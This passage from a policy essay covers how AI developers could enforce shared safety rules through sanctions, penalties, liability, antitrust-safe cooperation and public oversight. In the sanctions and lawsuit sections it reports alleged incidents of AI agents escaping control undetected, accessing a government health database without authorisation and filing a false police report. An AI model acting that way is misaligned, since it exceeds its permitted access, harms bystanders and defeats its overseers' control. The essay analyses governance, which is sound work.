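OpenAI did keep one precise promise that a public official could enforce. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's attorney general so that it could restructure. The agreement gave the nonprofit that controls the company a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), the nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The site calls this the bare minimum, since only two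 of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit outside the company's board. That may be a fair criticism of the agreement, but OpenAI did what it required. This is only one case, and the promise was easy to keep, but it fits the view that clear wording and a credible enforcer make a difference.

### Experiments with talk and punishment

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether groups keep to a rule better when they can talk, punish one another, or both. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of eight people a shared resource that paid less per unit the more they all used it. In some versions the players could talk, and in some they could pay a fee to fine another player. With the larger of two budgets, the groups earned roughly these shares of the most they could have made:

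| What players could do | Share of the maximum earned | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could fine each other but not talk spent most of their gains on punishment. Those who had agreed on a plan and chosen to allow fines rarely needed them. Talk helped even without fines. Ostrom notes in *Beyond Markets and States* that game theory predicts otherwise, since breaking a promise carries no penalty. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. There too, penalties did not increase the harvest unless the players could also talk.

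*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that punishment could sustain cooperation without communication. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project, which paid every member 0.4 for each token contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 0.4 × 80 = 32. A player who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything earned 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

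Without punishment, members of groups that stayed together gave an average of 7.5 tokens a round over ten rounds, and 3.2 in the last. When players could see what each person had given and pay to reduce that person's earnings, the average rose to 17, and to 18.2 in the last round. In these groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average typically lost 68 percent of their earnings for the round. A penalty of that size would have cut the free rider's 44 to about 14, far below the 32 earned by cooperating. Punishment also raised contributions among strangers who changed groups every round, but they gave only 11.5 tokens on average and never settled on a common standard.

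These results are a reason for rivals to discuss a rule before anyone enforces it. They are weaker evidence that companies would punish one another well. The players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew at once who had given too little, while evidence about AI developers is slow to arrive and open to dispute. The players also punished out of anger, and they paid to do it anonymously. A company's directors would ask what the company stood to gain, and would worry about retaliation from a rival that might also be a supplier or customer.

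A company could also gain by punishing an innocent competitor. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Players in some cities often punished people who had given generously, and cooperation improved much less in those cities. Rival developers can help write the penalties, but someone other than a rival should decide who deserves them.

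### A ladder of sanctions

Graduated sanctions start small and increase when breaches are more serious or repeated. The list below orders the penalties available for AI developers roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Who can apply it | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Evaluators, regulators, an industry body | The company ignores it while the public knows nothing |
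| Public finding | Evaluators, regulators, the press | Companies give evaluators less access next time |
| Loss of shared information | Other members of the agreement | The company misses a warning that would have prevented an accident |
| Expulsion | Other members | The company is free of the rules |
| Lost customers or insurance | Buyers and insurers | Buyers move to a cheaper and less careful developer |
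| Withheld computing power | Chip makers, cloud firms, governments | A supplier uses the power against a competitor |
| Fine | Regulators and courts | The company treats it as a business cost, or hides more |
| Court order | A judge, at the request of officials or sometimes private groups | The order stops safety repairs along with everything else |

Most breaches will probably be mistakes, and companies should feel able to report them, so a private warning is a good first response. But the warning needs a deadline, which the nuclear operators' private warnings at Peach Bottom lacked. An AI agreement could make a warning public automatically if the company has not fixed the problem within 14 days.

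Serious breaches should draw heavier penalties from the start. A developer that forgot to record an inspection of its test environment might get a warning, and one that did it again within a year might face a public finding. A developer that concealed a model's escape should face a fine immediately. If a model is still loose, stopping the work comes before any penalty.

Members could respond to a breach by suspending the company's vote on new rules or its access to joint research. Unlike expulsion, this would keep the company bound by the rules. But members should never withhold warnings about dangers, because a company that has just been careless probably needs them most.

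Withholding computing power comes closest to what browser makers did to careless certificate authorities, because it takes effect quickly and does not require a trial. A cloud firm could state in its contracts that it will suspend a developer's new training runs if an independent evaluator finds a breach, but keep existing services running for hospitals and other customers. The evaluator's independence would matter most where the supplier also builds models. Rivals or suppliers that agreed among themselves to cut a company off might break competition law.

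### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier payoff example, a company that broke the rule earned 15 in a single period instead of 10, a gain of 5. If checkers catch one breach in four, the company expects to pay a quarter of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 20 to make the breach unprofitable. In general, if G is the gain and p is the chance of paying, the penalty must exceed G/p. If the chance is one in 20, the penalty must exceed 100, which is why better checking can be worth more than higher fines.

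In this sum, p is the chance that the company actually pays. If the regulator wins only half its cases, the penalty for a breach that checkers detect one time in four must exceed 40. Delay also weakens a fine. If a company discounts a payment by 5 percent for each quarter it can put off paying, a fine paid two years later would have to be about 30 to deter as much as an immediate fine of 20.

Existing fines look small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals less than eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for repeated violations equals about 23 minutes.

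European fines can be much larger. Under the AI Act, the maximum for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate is about $2 billion. But the Act uses revenue from the previous financial year, which greatly lowers the maximum for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and 3 percent of a year's revenue at that rate is about $170 million.

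Suppose a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue skips a test and launches a model two weeks early. If the model raises revenue by 5 percent, the company gains about $130 million. If the company has a one-in-four chance of being fined, the penalty would have to exceed $520 million to deter it. The European maximum would be large enough if calculated on current revenue, but not on the previous year's. California's would be more than 500 times too small, unless the attorney general could persuade a court to count hundreds of violations.

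A penalty measured in time would avoid the need to estimate revenue. If developers adopted Anthropic's 14-day speed limit as a common rule and evaluators caught one breach in four, the penalty could be a further wait of more than 56 days. It would affect a large company as much as a small one. But evaluators would have to check the longer wait too, and no such penalty would deter a company that expected to win the race before the wait ended.

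### Lawsuits and insurance

Victims can also make a breach costly by suing. In American negligence law, a company generally has to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A shared norm can help a victim show what reasonable care would have been, especially if the company had agreed to follow it. Companies can be liable even when no norm exists. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be behind in its precautions. However, a company's lawyers may advise it not to agree to a strict norm that a victim could later use against it.

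Amodei and Mowshowitz both want developers to remain liable in proportion to their fault, but both reject the idea that liability alone would make AI safe. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a $10 billion precaution would cut its probability by half a percentage point. The precaution is worth $50 billion to society. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so the precaution would save it no more than $5 billion in expected losses. Since that is less than the $10 billion price, the company has a financial reason to skip the precaution.

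Insurance would normally help to fill this gap. But Anthropic warned in a November filing for its share offering that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). For smaller harms, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, insurers could still require a second team to inspect the test environment before offering coverage. But they have few past claims to base prices on, and some may find it easier to exclude AI from their policies altogether.

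American nuclear law makes operators share the cost of very large accidents. Each operator buys about $500 million of ordinary insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which creates a pool of about $16 billion. AI developers could make a similar promise. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each pledged $5 billion, victims would have a $30 billion fund and each company would have a strong reason to care about the others' precautions. In the earlier payoff example, the pledge would increase x, the loss a company expects from a rival's breach. Congress also capped nuclear operators' liability. AI developers would probably ask for a cap too, which would leave the public to pay for the worst disasters.

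Others have gone to court before any catastrophe. On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and that the company did not find out for days. It also lists later incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot control their systems, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger.

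The law serves their purpose because it lets a judge order a company to stop a practice before a disaster happens. But private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups worried mainly about the future. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including AI that improves itself and the development of superintelligence. The judge would have to decide what makes either one illegal and which models count as new. An order would also leave every other developer free to continue. A complete freeze therefore seems unlikely. The judge could more easily grant and supervise a narrower order, such as one barring the companies from running unfiltered hacking tests until an outsider had inspected the test environment.

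Even an unsuccessful suit could discourage companies from speaking openly about risk. The complaint uses Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" against his company, and executives elsewhere may conclude that giving no number is safer. Companies preparing to sell shares still have to describe serious risks to investors, so the law protects some of this candour. But developers also face legal pressure not to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four of them for allegedly agreeing to do so, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

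### Rewards and the race to the top

A penalty works only if somebody detects the breach, while a reward can require the company to prove that it has behaved well. For example, governments could buy AI only from developers with a recent independent audit. A company that refused the audit would lose the contract even if nobody had found a breach. A $500 million contract is worth 500 times California's maximum fine of $1 million.

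Officials might use contracts to reward something other than safety. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses and sought defence work. An independent body should therefore decide whether a developer has met the safety conditions, which should be public.

A safe harbour is a legal protection for companies that meet a stated standard. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if they follow a recognised cybersecurity programme. Amodei would allow no such protection for frontier AI, but a narrower version could answer much of his objection. It would protect companies that had met the standard from punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct, but they would still have to compensate their victims.

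Outside researchers need protection too. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of only 34 percent for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and they cite earlier work on researchers who fear legal action for probing models. A developer could promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and reports the results privately first, and it would give up very little by doing so.

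Careful companies may also find it easier to hire. Amodei calls his wider strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes its rivals to copy it. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers a false impression of how much it matters.

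Hiring can spread only practices that are worth their cost. Suppose a safety policy attracts ten more researchers, each worth $5 million to the company. Rivals have a reason to copy it if it costs them less than $50 million, but not if it costs $130 million by delaying a launch two weeks, as in the earlier example. The record of safety policies fits this fairly well. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and METR later counted 12, but four leading developers then weakened the part that might have forced them to stop. Some cited what their competitors might do, so companies can copy one another's weakened commitments as well as their good practices.

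The main objection is still that setting an example while leading the field also speeds up the race, as Amodei concedes. He says the strategy works best for the leader but still works to some extent for other companies, and Mowshowitz takes the latter point as a reason not to lead. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for practices that rivals can copy from a published document, since it matters little whether the company that wrote it is first or second. It is weaker for slowing development, because the leader's restraint gives the others the most room to slow down.

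## Cooperating without breaking competition law or excluding the public

Developers that agree on a rule, check one another and punish whoever breaks it behave much like a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell or fix what they charge. Cartels have been illegal in the United States since the Sherman Act of 1890, and a good motive does little to excuse one. Private deals between rivals can hurt their customers, and in AI they could also let a few companies decide for everyone how fast a powerful technology arrives.

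### Why a good motive is not enough

The Sherman Act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal automatically, or "per se", and courts will not consider the rivals' reasons for making them. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as a limit on output.

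Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this argument without asking whether it was true, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry that wants an exception has to persuade Congress.

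AI developers who say that racing is too dangerous are making nearly the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to them, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. This difference is real but perhaps smaller than it looks, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

In the 1978 decision, the Court did accept that a profession's rules can sometimes help competition. A shared safety test lets customers compare the safety of two models, which they could not otherwise judge. For a developer's lawyer, that would be a much better defense of the test than arguing that developers are racing too fast.

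Lawyers are cautious because losing an antitrust suit can be expensive. Private claimants can recover three times what they lost. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for chatbots, and a court finds that a joint slowdown made each subscription worth 5 percent less. The loss is $240 million a year, or $720 million when tripled, and any one of the companies could have to pay all of it. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't object to the agreement.

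### Which acts carry the most risk

| What the rivals do | Risk under American law | What changes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about threats | Low | Rises if they also exchange launch dates, prices or research plans |
| Use common safety tests | Low to moderate | Falls if each company decides alone how to act on the results |
| Agree on limits to what they release | High | Falls if the limit is brief and tied to a specific danger |
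| Slow down together | Very high | Mostly disappears if a law requires the slowdown |
| Boycott a developer that will not join | Very high | Falls if the members control nothing that the developer needs |

Sharing threat information is the safest form of cooperation because Congress has already protected part of it. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats for security purposes. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this already covers some safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so. But ArcaMax reported in June that a long-term renewal of the law was held up. In November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups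 want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*.

Common tests become legally riskier when companies also agree on what must follow from a result. Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, if one company fails a test, the others must pause too. Felstead considers the version with a shared auditor more defensible than a direct pact, because each company signs its own contract with the auditor. That version is still not safe, because courts have long been willing to find an agreement among rivals when each signs a similar contract with the same go-between, knowing that the others will sign as well.

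A limit on releases is easier to defend when it serves a narrow joint project, such as repairing a flaw that several models share. PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* reports advice to tie every restriction to a stated purpose, document the reasons and review them regularly, since a restriction can outlast its original justification. Giving a release limit an expiry date would achieve much of this.

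A boycott can be illegal even when it enforces a safety standard. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry laboratory had refused its product a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Under later decisions, a boycott is automatically illegal mainly when the group dominates a market or controls something its target needs, but the largest cloud firms and chip makers probably do control something AI developers need. A cloud firm that decides by itself to suspend a careless developer therefore faces much less legal risk than three firms that decide together.

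Even a public offer to a rival can lead to action under competition law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce that law, took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. An executive had told investors on a conference call that the company would stop cutting prices if its rival did the same. Felstead quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A promise to be careful is very different from an offer to end a price war, but in both cases a company tells a rival what the rival would get in return. Felstead sees a similar weakness in OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious rival, because the rival would presumably have to agree.

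Notification, verification and penalties make a joint pause likely to hold, but Felstead observes that they also prove there was an agreement. A company can avoid this problem by promising alone and unconditionally, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but then it has no assurance that anyone will follow.

### The European position

European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. But it exempts an agreement that brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, after estimating that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. In 2021, by contrast,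 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

By analogy, rivals that agree on a minimum standard of testing have a fair chance of complying with European competition law. An agreed limit on capability would be harder to justify, especially if every leading developer joined and little competition remained. Felstead quotes European guidance that joint research is most useful when partners bring complementary skills, which favours sharing safety methods over sharing a timetable. An American exemption would not protect companies from the European Commission, so those that sell in both places need a plan that satisfies both sets of rules.

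### The dispute of 2026

When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, he asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. He compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

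Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have been talking about different kinds of cooperation. Developers can probably share warnings and test methods without a waiver, but they would probably need one to limit the rate of progress, which is part of Amodei's plan.

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying customers. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public exchange on September 12, and that customers would get less for their money. The subscribers object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation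 or even an exemption.

The subscribers' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Four executives who endorse the same idea within nine hours may have decided independently, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that alleging similar behaviour alone is not enough for such a case to proceed. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, which is harder because the models they pay for kept improving quickly. The suit looks weak on the public evidence, but private messages between the companies could change that, and a defendant can spend years and a great deal of money before winning.

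Congress had begun work on a narrower answer before the essay appeared. In June, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an exemption for rivals that exchange information about AI security risks or coordinate delays to reduce them. In July, he and Representative George Whitesides joined Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks in introducing the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks's office called the bill a way to fight Chinese espionage, while the title of Schiff's announcement put "distillation" first, which means copying a model by training another on its answers.

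The sponsors' one-page summary describes the protection as an "affirmative defense" for companies that cooperate in good faith and only on a covered security risk, such as theft, distillation or the use of a model as a weapon. A company using this defence can still be sued, and must then prove that it qualifies. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the Senate version, says companies could also coordinate limited delays or restrictions if they notify the Justice Department in writing. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any abuse, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides.

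In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill because they think fear of antitrust law deters legitimate security work. The bill would help most where the legal risk is already fairly low. That seems to include a brief joint delay while companies fix a flaw that helps people make weapons, but not an open-ended slowdown meant to give safety research time to catch up.

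The bill's prospects are uncertain. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, before further negotiations. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published experts' answers on antitrust exemptions in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most also opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that, after the engineers' case, agencies could lawfully weigh safety against competition at all. The Chamber chose the experts and did not say how many answered,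 so the survey is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

### Comparing the legal routes

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department | A statement of whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan | Lawsuits by customers and states |
| Standards body | Common tests, written under open procedures | Liability for the companies that take part |
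| Exemption passed by Congress | Protection in American courts for the acts it lists | Foreign law, and abuse if the list is too long |
| Talks convened by government | An official who can keep the discussion to safety | Nearly everything, unless a statute adds protection |

Companies can already ask for a review letter. Felstead considers this more onerous than general guidance, but it can be quick if officials want. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. A similar promise for AI safety would require little of the agencies. A letter about common tests or incident reports would probably satisfy most boards, since few customers would sue over those. A letter about a slowdown would be much less useful, because it would not have stopped the September suit.

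The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice currently have no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the previous ones in December 2024 "without providing any replacement guidance", as CEI, a free-market advocacy group, complained. According to ProMarket, they opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. a16z (2026), an investment firm that backs many small technology companies, told them that unclear rules hurt small firms most, which may abandon a lawful project because they cannot afford an investigation.

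It is hard to say how much useful work the legal uncertainty prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm lies in projects that never happen, which nobody can count. The best example is a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators kept unreleased models out, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well. Lehane's account of cooperation in 2026 suggests that the fear is not overwhelming.

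Standards bodies have a good record on technical detail, but a company can swing a vote by recruiting new members. In the early 1980s the National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model safety code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. A standards body for AI would need rules against bloc voting from the start.

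Of the four routes, only an act of Congress could make a joint slowdown reasonably safe under antitrust law, and a mandate would be better than an exemption. Felstead notes that if the law required developers to stop at a certain threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. A mandate would also bind companies that would never have joined a voluntary pact.

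The Defense Production Act of 1950 could turn government-convened talks into voluntary agreements among competitors, sponsored by the president, that give companies following them a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less restrictive would work, officials chair the meetings, and the government keeps a full transcript. In 2020 federal emergency officials used the act to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. This process would suit AI safety better than an unrecorded meeting of chief executives, but the president would have to decide that the national defence required it, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings that such a decision would rest on.

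### Rules that suit the companies that wrote them

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the firms they regulate instead of the public. The antitrust exemption that developers want would make capture easier, because they would decide together what counts as safe. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the call for an exemption as "a ruse".

The simplest version of the charge is about cost. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for any maker of generic drugs to complete.

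Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or models below the frontier. A revenue threshold does protect small firms, for which a fixed cost is a larger share of revenue. If the rules cost every company $5 million a year, a firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than a hundredth of one percent at its annual revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. If the rules applied only from $500 million in revenue, as in California, no company would pay more than 1 percent.

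Exempting firms by revenue could miss a well-funded newcomer that trains a dangerous model before it has sold much. The most important duties, such as testing whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, should therefore depend on what the model can do, while paperwork requirements can depend on revenue. Small firms whose models reach the capability threshold should get public money or free testing.

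Karpf's complaint is about who chooses the rules, so limiting duties to large companies does not answer it. He expects Anthropic to change its proposals whenever they get in its way. A rule can favour its author even if it costs rivals little money. For instance, choosing loss per token as a measure would have suited OpenAI better than Anthropic, and a developer that lets anyone download its models would find it nearly impossible to meet a duty to withdraw a faulty one.

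Karpf also thinks that evaluators inside a company will either take jobs there or be outmatched, because they earn so much less, and that outside monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it. He is probably right that voluntary monitoring will weaken when it becomes expensive. But none of this is an argument against having rules, because without them the leading companies decide everything, which is a more complete form of capture. Self-serving rules can be remedied by letting people with other interests change them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that rules set in advance can even encourage innovation by companies that build on the big developers' models.

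### Giving outsiders real influence

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose in *The Last Vote* that public involvement should grow with the danger. Low-risk uses of AI would get public comment periods and hearings, and medium-risk uses would get citizens' panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, affected groups would share formal authority, including vetoes and a right of appeal. Nobody has tried the whole proposal, although other industries have tried most of its parts. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit it is unclear how to identify legitimate representatives of a community, or how to make powerful companies comply.

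Giving outside groups seats in a governance body is easy, but the seats often bring little influence. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a report by the research group MSI Integrity, found that of 40 international bodies that set standards for business and claimed to include all sides, only about one in eight had people affected by the companies' conduct on its governing body. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded in 2016, because it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes.

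Public members of a board have more influence when they can block decisions. If they hold three of twelve seats, the nine company members can outvote them even under a three-quarters rule. If they hold five and decisions require two-thirds, the companies need at least one public member's vote. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, goes further by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal weight, so timber companies cannot win by recruiting more members, as the steel makers did. Equal votes have not guaranteed good results, however. Greenpeace, a founding member, left the council's international body in 2018 because it thought certification was failing to protect forests in some regions.

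Public members of a rule-making body cannot block an agreement just by walking out. In 2014 the US Commerce Department brought companies and campaigners together to write a code of conduct for facial recognition. After more than a year, nine privacy and consumer groups left because companies would not accept that they should need permission to identify a stranger on the street. The others finished the code without them. An AI body could prevent this by making any legal protection conditional on the consent of its public members, so that companies would lose that protection if the public members left.

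Vetoes can also do harm, since a group that can block any decision can block an urgent repair. Public members of an AI body should be able to veto a decision to weaken a safeguard or extend the companies' antitrust protection, but not a decision to stop a dangerous test. Their seats need protection too. In 2000 ICANN, which manages the internet's system of names, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, but it abolished those elections two years later.

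Publishing minutes costs little, lets outsiders see who argued for what, and gives companies evidence that they talked about safety and not about prices. Some details of a flaw would have to stay secret until developers had fixed it, but the subject of the meeting, the votes and the reasons rarely would. PolicyRisk's summary of the Banks-Schiff bill, however, mentions protection against public disclosure of what companies submit. Congress could keep that protection for technical details and require the rest to be published within, say, 30 days.

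Outsiders also need money to analyze what they receive. Karpf mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid $1 million a year into an independent fund, the fund could employ 15 specialists for civil society at that salary. Similarly, California has long required electricity and gas utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to a decision about the utilities' rates. The European Union funds consumer and environmental groups to help develop technical standards, but these groups generally have no vote.

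Citizens' panels bring in people who have no organisation behind them. Organisers choose members by lot, give them time to hear experts and ask them for recommendations. A panel's influence depends most on what the government then does with those recommendations. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens to design a new voting system and promised beforehand to put their choice to a referendum, so nobody could shelve it before the public voted. It won 58 percent, just short of the 60 percent required. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate change "without filter". His government then dropped or diluted many of them, and when the members graded its response in 2021, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

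AI companies have so far decided for themselves how much influence to give the public. In 2023 Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. The company later chose to add one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to those that guided its commercial model.

### Telling consultation from shared power

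In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, distinguished citizens who can make themselves heard from citizens who can make sure that anyone acts on what they say. Five questions apply her distinction to an AI body:

1. Can the public members stop a decision that every company wants?
2. Do they see the evidence before the decision, with enough time and paid help to understand it?
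3. Does somebody other than the companies choose them, pay them and decide whether they stay?
4. If the body rejects their advice, must it publish its reasons by a fixed date?
5. Can anyone name a decision that changed because of them?

A body that fails the first question is only consulting the public, however well it does on the others. If it passes the first but fails the second or third, its public members will seldom be able to use their power. Answering the fifth question requires a year or two of records. The White House accord fails the first question because it has no public members.

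## Dealing with developers outside the agreement

The White House accord also leaves out most of the world's AI developers. These outsiders include American companies that did not sign, developers whose models anyone can download, and developers in rival states, above all China. These groups overlap. Outsiders can catch up during the months that members spend on safety, and they can release a dangerous model that every member would have held back.

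### How much of the frontier must join

An agreement doesn't need every developer, but members will keep it only if enough of their competitors do. In the earlier payoff example, a company earned 10 or 1 by keeping the rule and 15 or 4 by breaking it, depending on whether its rival kept it. Suppose fellow members make up a fraction f of a company's competition, outsiders never keep the rule, and profits change in proportion to f. Keeping the rule then pays 1 + 9f in every period. Breaking it pays 4 + 11f once and 4 afterwards, because the other members stop cooperating. With prompt detection, a company does at least as well by keeping the rule when

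1 + 9f ≥ (1 − d)(4 + 11f) + 4d

This simplifies to f ≥ 3/(11d − 2). If the discount factor d is 0.9, members have to make up at least 38 percent of the competition. If d is 0.5, they have to make up 86 percent.

How many developers need to join an agreement to protect the public depends on the danger. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, and a shared rule cuts that to 0.5 percent. The yearly chance that at least one of them loses control is 18 percent if none join, between 10 and 11 percent if six join, and 5 percent if all ten do. Each developer that joins therefore lowers the overall risk, even if others stay out.

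Misuse is different because a criminal needs only one capable model, so members who withhold a dangerous ability mostly gain time for defenders. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, an American developer found in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which anyone can download, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Defenders can repair a lot of software in five months, but not all of it.

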